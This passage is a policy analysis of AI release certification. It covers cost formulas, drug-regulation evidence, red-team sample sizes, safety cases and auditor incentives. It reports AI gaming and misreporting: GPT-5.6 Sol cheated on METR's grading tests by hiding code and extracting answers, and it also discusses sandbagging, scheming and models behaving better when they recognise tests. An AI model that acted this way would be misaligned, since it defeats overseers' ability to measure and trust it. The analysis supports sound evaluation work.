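| Chance that the system is unsafe (p) | 5% | above 9.1% | above 3.4% |
| Monthly chance of disaster if unsafe (h) | 2% | above 3.8% | above 1.2% |
| Loss in a disaster (L) | $100 billion | above $190 billion | above $67 billion |
| Monthly benefit if safe (B) | $200 million | below $105 million | below $300 million |
| Months until a finding (d) | 3 | no effect | below 5.7 |
| Share of unsafe systems caught (s) | 80% | no effect | above 53% |
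| Share of safe systems passed (c) | 90% | no effect | above 79% |

When the chance that a system is unsafe lies between 3.4% and 9.1%, which default costs less depends on whether the developer can recall the release. In that range, a government that accepted the calculation's other inputs could reasonably restrict published weights by default, because they can't be recalled, and permit hosted releases, because they can.

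The size of the loss can outweigh every other factor. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, restriction is cheaper even for a hosted system when more than one system in 1,000 is unsafe. Someone who shares Wasil's view of the stakes could accept every other number in the example and still want restriction for every system.

Nobody has good values for p. Carpenter and Ezell cite the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't attach probabilities to them. They think AI may be worse, because some of its harms are hard to imagine in advance. If a regulator knows only that p is between 1% and 20%, neither formula gives it an answer. The evaluator's shares, s and c, are also poorly known for AI, because there are few dangerous systems with known flaws to test evaluators on.

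A hosted system can be recalled only if somebody closes the tier, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not guarantee that after an unfavourable report. If nobody ever acted on adverse findings, restriction would prevent $1.54 billion of harm after the wait and lose $456 million of benefit from safe systems that fail evaluation, a net gain of about $1.08 billion. Permission's advantage from the three-month wait is $270 million, a quarter of that gain. Restriction would therefore be the cheaper default, even for hosted systems, if developers ignored more than about a quarter of adverse findings.

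### What the formulas leave out

Some of the simplifications don't change the result here. The formulas give an unsafe system no benefits, although it may be useful until it causes a disaster. Counting those benefits raises the cost of restriction in the irreversible case from $1.03 billion to about $1.25 billion, still below the $1.54 billion of harm that restriction prevents. The $38.4 billion figure also leaves out the three months before the finding, when an unsafe system already public could do harm. Including them raises the harm prevented to about $1.72 billion.

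Other simplifications could matter more. The formulas express deaths in money and treat the restricted tier as harmless, although the attack on Hugging Face showed that it isn't. They also ignore the cost of testing and assume that developers behave the same way under both defaults.

Publishing weights may change p, the chance of an unsafe release. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. Anyone can make such a change to a downloaded model, and the modified copies never go back to the evaluator. Suppose this raises p from 5% to 15%, and the evaluator tests only the original version, so it catches no more unsafe systems than before. Restriction still prevents $1.54 billion of expected harm and is still the cheaper default. But the systems that pass now carry about $4.2 billion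 of expected harm, up from $384 million, so the certificate is a poor reason to think a release is safe.

### When use teaches more than testing

Recalling an AI system is often possible but costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects on other people become clearer only after they have begun, when undoing them is costly. They work out when a regulator should commit in advance not to review an activity again. For AI, such a commitment would assure customers that a hosted model would stay available, but it would give up the main advantage of hosting, which is the ability to withdraw the model later.

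Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, divide the process into two phases. A company first pays for experiments and decides whether to introduce a product. After introduction, people keep learning about the product, perhaps at a different speed, and it comes off the market once enough bad news accumulates. Henry and colleagues conclude that when a regulator requires authorization, it should be lenient.

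That conclusion suits hosted models whose problems show up gradually. In the example above, disaster comes without warning. If monitoring gave enough warning to prevent half of the disasters, the expected monthly harm from a recallable system would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and the case for permission would be stronger. Monitoring can't prevent disasters this way once a model's weights are published, or when the disaster itself is the first sign of trouble.

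Drug approvals are reversible in practice, somewhat like the release of a hosted model. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can remove a drug from the market, although patients who have already taken it may have suffered permanent harm.

### When developers choose what to submit

The formulas treat the evaluator's caseload as given, but developers consider the likely verdict when choosing which systems to submit. Carpenter and Ting modeled this problem mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) and tested the model on FDA decisions.

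In the model, a firm has a product that is somewhat better or somewhat worse, and only the firm knows which. It can submit the product, give up, or pay for a public trial that succeeds or fails. It can run at most two trials. The regulator sees the trial results and wants higher quality than the firm does. The better product meets the regulator's standard after one success, while the worse one needs two.

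Products with a single success are difficult to judge. If the regulator approved them all, firms with the worse kind of product would submit early too, and the average quality could fall below the standard. If it rejected them all, it would turn away the better ones. In the equilibrium where firms submit early, the regulator approves only some of these products, at a rate that leaves a firm with the worse kind indifferent between submitting and running another trial. The regulator therefore approves some products below the standard and rejects some above it, even though it uses its information as well as it can. It can deter the worst submissions, but it has trouble screening out products just below the standard.

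The model also predicts which firms are more likely to get bad products approved. When testing has been short, these should more often be large firms, for which tests are cheap. Small firms find tests more expensive, so those with weak products have more reason to submit early, and the regulator is more suspicious when they do. When testing has been long, the pattern reverses. A small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests seems confident in its product, so the regulator approves more of what it submits, including more bad products.

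The drug data support part of this. Carpenter and Ting looked at 1,071 drugs and counted an approval as a likely error if the drug was later withdrawn in at least one highly developed foreign market. Among the more experienced firms, and for drugs with long development times, greater experience was associated with fewer withdrawals, as the model predicts. The evidence for short development times is much weaker. When they used later changes to a drug's safety labelling as the sign of error instead, they found the predicted pattern clearly in only one sample, of 18 drugs. The results are also observational, and the measures are rough, since a foreign withdrawal or a new warning doesn't prove that the original approval was a mistake.

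If the result also holds for AI, evaluators should be especially wary of quick submissions from large developers. Most frontier developers are large, and their release schedules leave little time for testing.

Self-selection also changes the cost calculation. Suppose under restriction half of the developers with unsafe systems never apply because they expect to fail, and a fifth of those with safe systems don't apply because the process is too much trouble. Restriction then keeps out 90% of unsafe systems instead of 80%, but it lets through only 72% of safe systems instead of 90%. In the irreversible case, restriction prevents $1.73 billion of harm and forgoes $1.85 billion of benefit, so permission is the slightly less costly default.

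An evaluator that looked only at its own caseload would miss most of this effect. Carpenter and Ting had reliable data on 16,723 drugs that had been tested in humans, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them to the FDA. Many of the others presumably didn't work, so the gap doesn't measure how many good drugs regulation discouraged. To measure that for AI, researchers would need records of systems that developers considered submitting but kept in the restricted tier.

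### Who controls the testing and the approval

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, add the cost of testing and ask who should control each step. A developer pays for research, and both the developer and the evaluator see the noisy results as they arrive. Each result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the chance that the product is good. The developer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Approval is irreversible.

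An evaluator that had to decide immediately would approve a product if the expected gain at least matched the expected loss. For example, if approving a good product gained the evaluator $1 million and approving a bad one cost it $4 million, it would approve if the chance that the product was good was at least 80%, because 0.8 × $1 million = 0.2 × $4 million.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

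- Under informer authority, the developer decides when to ask for approval but may ask only once. It stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches 80%, since further evidence could only hurt its chances.
- With no commitment, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. It holds out for more than 80%, because it doesn't pay for the research. The developer faces a longer and more expensive path to approval, so it gives up sooner after bad results.
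- Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator announces its standard in advance. It does best with a standard that is lower than it would insist on without commitment, because this encourages the developer to keep testing a product whose early results are poor.

The evaluator with no commitment approves the fewest bad products but loses the most good ones because developers abandon them. Informer authority has the opposite pattern, and evaluator commitment falls in between.

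The paper's most useful result for AI certification is probably that both the evaluator and the developer do better when the evaluator commits to a standard, whatever the research costs. If developers give up early because the evaluator can always ask for one more test, the evaluator learns less about the systems it is supposed to judge. The result supports fixing the certification standard before testing starts, although new kinds of danger would make a fixed standard harder to defend for AI than in the model.

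If research were free and delay did no harm, a committed evaluator would make no errors, while informer authority would let through too many bad products. Once research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, informer authority produces more total benefit than evaluator commitment. The evaluator ignores the developer's research costs and its gains from approval, so it demands more evidence than the extra certainty is worth.

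This result does not prove that permission by default leads to smaller losses overall, because even under informer authority the product needs the evaluator's approval. The nearest historical example is the early drug market, where companies presented their evidence and doctors decided whether to use the drug. The paper's measure of total benefit also includes only the developer and the evaluator, so it counts harm to the victims of an AI-assisted attack only if the evaluator's losses include that harm. An evaluator acting only for the developer's customers would leave those victims out.

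Henry and Ottaviani also consider an evaluator that acts for society and counts the cost of research. Sometimes its best choice is to commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, to discourage tests that are worth more to the company than to the public, or to block unpromising research. The FDA has a similar power over human trials. It put 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold, and later allowed about half of those. An AI evaluator might need this power too, since a test can harm outsiders, as happened at Hugging Face.

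So s and c don't move independently. Suppose a stricter evaluator catches 95% of unsafe systems instead of 80%, but its demands lead developers to abandon more safe ones, so only 70% of safe systems get through. In the irreversible case, restriction would then prevent $1.82 billion of harm and cost $1.94 billion of benefit. Permission would become the cheaper default, even though the evaluator catches more unsafe systems.

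### What delay has cost in drug approval

Drug regulation is an obvious source of figures on the harm caused by waiting, but the best-known estimates are weak. Critics of the FDA have long pointed to beta-blockers, which reduce the workload of the heart. The physician William Wardell estimated that the late introduction of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but they say Wardell made it without a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it. In a later account, Philip Hilts gives fewer deaths and blames the FDA less, but Carpenter and Ting find that his account also lacks detail.

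The usual example of harm from approving a drug too soon is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it. In a memorandum that Carpenter and Ting describe as controversial, FDA epidemiologist David Graham suggested that use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. That is roughly 5,000 to 11,000 a year, about the same scale as Wardell's figure for delay. Both examples are famous because they are extreme, so neither shows the average harm from delaying a drug or approving one too soon.

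For drugs, false restriction mostly takes the form of delay. Carpenter and Ting observe that the United States eventually approves most drugs that other countries have approved, so the waiting time d probably matters more than the share of good products that the regulator permanently rejects. Delay may be more serious for AI in that a three-month wait can take up much more of a product's useful life. A better model may replace an AI system within two years, while doctors can prescribe a good drug for decades. But the benefit lost each month is small if customers already have a model that is nearly as good. The supposed toll of delaying alprenolol was so high because patients were thought to have no good substitute.

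A change in American law gives some evidence about whether faster review leads to more mistakes. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire about 600 more examiners, and the agency agreed to review 90% of ordinary new drugs within 12 months by 1997. Approval times fell appreciably, but the time companies spent on clinical trials did not. The FDA had estimated that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market. That figure measures revenue, but the calculation here requires an estimate of the benefit to patients.

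Carpenter and Ting found that when approval times fell, the rate of likely errors tended to fall too, contrary to some critics' argument that the faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through. The result was statistically significant for only one of their two measures, which was based on drugs that never entered several foreign markets. Their model could explain this, because when submitting a drug is less burdensome, a submission is a weaker sign of the company's confidence, so the regulator approves less readily. But they couldn't measure how serious the errors were, and methods of detecting hazards may have improved over the same years.

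Carpenter and Ting's result is too uncertain to show that faster review is safer, but it does not support the idea that a better-staffed regulator has to choose between speed and care. In the irreversible example, cutting the wait from three months to one without reducing the evaluator's accuracy would save $380 million in expected benefit per system.

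## What an evaluator must show before a wider tier opens

The drawbacks of each default depend on how many unsafe systems the evaluator catches and how many safe ones it passes. Both numbers depend on what the evaluator has to show. A rule requiring only that a system be "safe" would leave the evaluator to decide which tests to run and when to stop.

### Four findings that could open a tier

An evaluator could base a certificate on any of these findings:

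- The system lacks the dangerous capability. Skilled testers can't get useful help with, say, a biological weapon, even with every safeguard switched off.
- The safeguards hold. The system has the capability, but classifiers, vetting or monitoring keep users from misusing it.
- The system behaves as intended. It doesn't cause harm on its own initiative, for example by attacking computers that have nothing to do with its task.
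- The benefits exceed the risks, which is the test in the FRONTIER Act.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability applies to the most tiers. If a model can't help someone build a weapon, it matters little who uses it or whether the developer publishes its weights, unless later training adds the capability. A finding about safeguards applies only to the arrangement the evaluator tested. Evidence about behaviour matters most when the wider tier gives the system more autonomy. To weigh benefits against risks, the evaluator also needs an estimate of the benefits, which safety tests don't provide.

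Developers usually assess capability first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As models improve, fewer will stay below the thresholds. A certificate for GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra, for example, would have had to rest on something other than a lack of cyber capability. Safeguards and behaviour are harder to verify than capability because they depend on what attackers will think of and on what the model does when it is not being observed.

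The Frontier Model Forum counts outsiders' work as third-party assessment whether they check the developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. Lending expertise would not support a certificate by itself. A biologist who designs a test for the developer's staff to run helps the developer but does not judge whether the model is safe.

### Checking a safety case

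A developer can set out its evidence for any of these findings in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case breaks a large claim, such as "this model can't cause severe harm", into smaller ones that somebody can check. The British nuclear industry began using the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

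Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Simplified, the argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests on stand-in tasks indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary stealth or the necessary awareness.

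If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, because lacking either ability is enough to stop it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside the company, much as an evaluator would, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

They first tried to establish what the claim covered. The case did not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An evaluator would need these answers before certifying a system.

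The reviewers challenged the first premise by looking for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was an accident, so it doesn't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. But DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, and this update got past ordinary controls.

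The second premise depends on test results. Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, so their findings are one-sided. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research. Even so, they identified gaps that would matter to anyone deciding whether to widen access. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months, equivalent to about three weeks of full-time work each, to produce a single round of comments.

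Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that developers tend to write AI safety cases after the system is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case that merely collects favourable results before launch may become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. An evaluator who arrives a month before release can criticize how a model was trained but will find it hard to get the training changed. Reviewing documents is also limited, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, because they describe how safeguards should work, and somebody still has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they do.

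### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers try n times to get dangerous help from a system and fail every time. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

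If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean record would be unlikely. It does not prove that the system never fails, nor is it an estimate that the system fails 1% of the time.

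Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and gives these sample sizes:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

One successful attack in 300 attempts, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the attack success rate from about 1% to about 1.6%, so a certification standard should state before testing how many successful attacks it allows.

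The required bound on the failure rate also depends on the size of the tier. For example, users of a restricted tier might make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, while users of the wider tier would make a million. An evaluator that wants no more than ten of them to succeed each year can accept a failure rate of 1% in the restricted tier, which takes about 300 trials without a failure to support. In the wider tier, the rate can be at most 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 such trials. A year of use in the restricted tier without a failure, even with perfect monitoring, would provide only 1,000 trials.

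The strength of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and regards releasing an unsafe one as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should open the tier only if the test results are at least 100 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If an unsafe system fails in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, that takes 915 trials without a failure. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

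### Why real tests support less

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, but testers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Three hundred prompts then count as roughly 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

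Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Anthropic reported that its 2023 model, Claude 2, had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore know the failure rate per prompt but can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

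The test tasks may also be unlike real use. If attackers in the wider tier ask for things that the test never covered, even a million clean trials put no limit on how often they will succeed. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that both sets differed clearly from the queries. A comparison with what attackers send would be more important, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow it.

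Evaluators can also fail to bring out what a model can do, a task they call elicitation. It may involve better instructions, extra tools or repeated attempts by an expert. Evaluators can check their elicitation on a control, a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether a model that shows no dangerous capability lacks it or the tests missed it.

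Good elicitation can replace thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. In Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed-list prompts without a failure, if an unsafe model fails one such prompt in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and nobody has shown that real campaigns separate models so well. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

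### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. The UK's AISI asked two Anthropic models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator that looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, even though it identified them far more often when asked.

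It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stating that they were being tested had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert misbehaviour.

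In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, and the model suspected a test in half of its runs, an evaluator would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5% when the rate in real use was 39%. But suspicion didn't always prevent unsafe behavior. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

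An error of a few percentage points would matter little for a frequent harm but could be decisive for a standard of 1 in 10,000, because a model that behaves badly only when it is confident nobody is testing it can pass any number of trials. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. A certification standard could at least require evaluators to report how often a model recognizes their tests, both when asked and in its own reasoning. It should not treat a model's failure to mention a test as proof that it didn't notice.

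### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June that appeared to give regulators a number they could use. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

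Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
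|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

If a certificate required a time horizon below 24 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual scoring and fail under the other two. Even the pass would be doubtful, since the confidence interval reaches 40 hours. When METR left out the attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a highly capable model.

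How an evaluator should score cheating depends on whether the certificate requires a finding about capability or about behaviour. For capability, scoring a cheat as a failure may hide what the model could have done honestly, while scoring it as a success may credit the model with work it couldn't do. For behaviour, the cheating is itself evidence against the model. Settling the scoring rule in advance would prevent an argument afterwards but would not make the estimate more accurate.

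METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged Sol "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it didn't believe Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers and could not have satisfied a rule that required a measured value below a limit.

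METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared several incidents, because it thought the company would probably notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would have to determine whether it had improved or had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR believes a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

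### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe how much access an auditor needs to reach different degrees of confidence. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. They also estimate costs, but call these estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
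|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with classifiers on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the inside of key models; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
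| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

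An AAL-1 auditor can report finding no evidence of a capability in three weeks of testing, but this conclusion applies to little beyond the system tested.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also uses access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A certificate based on a lack of capability would therefore need an AAL-2 audit if there were any serious suspicion of sandbagging.

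At AAL-3, the auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they doubt private auditors could do this without government involvement.

Current practice mostly reaches AAL-1 at best. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users, and a few had more. METR's access to Sol looks like AAL-1, since it included the model's raw reasoning, a second version that METR calls "railfree", and OpenAI's answers to questions about its claims. OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Developers can often decide whether outsiders test the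 safeguards at all. In its framework, one company promises such tests only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors agreed on methods. They thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were quite uncertain about both. Any AAL-2 audit completed since that forecast has attracted little notice.

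The audit level also affects how long a system must wait. An AAL-1 audit could fit into the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for voluntary review, but an AAL-2 audit could fit only if the auditor started while the developer was still building the system.

### Safe enough, or no worse than the rest

An absolute standard limits the risk itself, like the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a major biological threat. A comparative standard requires only that the system be no more dangerous than models people can already use. The EU's Code of Practice applies a comparative standard when it exempts "similarly safe" models from external evaluation. METR has also reached comparative conclusions, such as that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5 in the threats it examined.

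Comparing a model with those already available makes most sense for misuse, because criminals who can get the same help elsewhere gain little from one more model. Anthropic used this argument as part of its defence of Fable 5. The argument is much less convincing for harm that a system causes by itself. If two models each delete important files once in every 10,000 tasks, the first model's availability doesn't make the second any safer, and twice as many tasks will mean twice as many deletions.

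Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every model passed. An evaluator could prevent this by comparing all new models with one fixed reference model. The reference would have to be available in the tier the new model would enter, because vetted defenders' access to a model is a poor reason to give everyone an equally capable one. If nobody has shown that the reference is safe, approving models that match it may only spread an existing problem.

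Standards that compare one model with another are often easier to argue about but not necessarily easier to test. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another fails half as often. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need to run about 3,679 prompts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bounding a single model's failure rate at 1% takes 299 prompts, provided none of them produces a failure. In practice, evaluators often compare models by judgement, as METR did with Sol.

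A comparison is least useful for the first model with a new capability, because nothing already available is similar. Claude Mythos Preview was in roughly this position in April 2026. An absolute standard would at least apply to such a model, even if an evaluator couldn't show that the model met it. For a model that closely resembles several others in the same tier, a comparison with a fixed reference is probably good enough for assessing misuse risk, and would leave evaluators more time for the models that need it.

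### Bans and false assurance

Suppose a law required 95% confidence that fewer than one dangerous request in a million succeeds. An evaluator using the 3/n rule would need about three million independent trials in which no dangerous request succeeded. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible. Under restriction by default, this law would ban every covered system from the wider tier, even though it reads like a testing requirement. Lawmakers might want such a ban for some systems, but they should then weigh the drawbacks of a ban rather than those of a three-month wait.

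Suppose the law required only that a model get through 300 dangerous test prompts without answering any. A model that answers one dangerous request in 1,000 would pass about 74% of the time. If users of the wider tier made a million dangerous requests a year, the model would answer about 1,000 of them. The same could happen under permission by default, but customers would have no certificate to reassure them. Evaluators may come under pressure to move from a stricter standard towards this kind if popular products keep failing.

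For very rare harms, a larger set of prompts can't solve this problem. Kaur recommends that evaluators say so and rely on other evidence. Expert campaigns are one option, but here too a stricter rule isn't always better. Suppose each campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and a model passes only if every campaign fails. If the campaigns are independent, two will catch 99% of unsafe models and let 81% of acceptable ones pass. Three will catch 99.9% of unsafe models and let about 73% of acceptable ones pass. With the earlier figures for an irreversible release, adding the third campaign would prevent about $17 million of expected harm per system and forgo about $370 million of expected benefit.

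## How payment, selection and blame affect the evaluator

The developer can often influence the income, access and future work of the evaluator who applies the certification standard. What the developer wants from the evaluator depends on whether systems stay restricted by default.

When systems are restricted by default, the developer needs a favourable finding to lift the restriction. If it can choose its evaluator, it can look for a lenient one or try another after a refusal. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that each evaluator catches 80% of unsafe systems and passes 90% of safe ones. An unsafe system then has a 20% chance of being certified by one evaluator. If the developer can try three evaluators whose errors are independent, and needs only one to certify the system, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Trying three evaluators also has a benefit, because it raises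 a safe system's chance of certification from 90% to 99.9%.

When deployment is permitted by default, the developer only has to avoid an adverse finding, and extra evaluators make one more likely. Three independent evaluators would all miss an unsafe system only 0.8% of the time, and at least one would wrongly object to 27% of safe systems. The developer does better with a single evaluator that has a narrow assignment, little time and a contract that keeps the results private. An honest report that covers very little is nearly as useful to the developer as a favourable one, so the evaluator doesn't have to lie.

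### Blame for only one kind of mistake

Evaluators can also be too strict, because everyone can see who certified a system that causes a disaster, while the people who would have benefited from a safe system rarely find out that an evaluator refused it.

In the earlier example of an irreversible release, a safe system brings $4.8 billion of benefit over 24 months and an unsafe one causes $38.4 billion of expected harm. An evaluator that gives both their full weight will certify a system if

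(1 − p) × $4.8 billion > p × $38.4 billion,

which means a chance p of being unsafe below 11.1%. If the evaluator expects blame for all of the harm but for only a tenth of the lost benefit, its limit falls to 1.2%. An evaluator that cares about the developer's whole benefit but only a tenth of the harm would certify up to 56%. All three could agree completely about the evidence.

Blame can make an evaluator more cautious without making it more accurate, as happened with credit rating agencies. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to more lawsuits and penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then gave companies' bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades.

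The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm from approving ineffective drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones. It finds that the usual statistical standard is too strict for the deadliest diseases but too lenient for some milder ones. If fear of blame were the only influence on regulators, the standard would probably be too strict for both.

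### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year. The plant chose the auditor and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

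- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had independent agencies repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they added a bonus for accurate reports.

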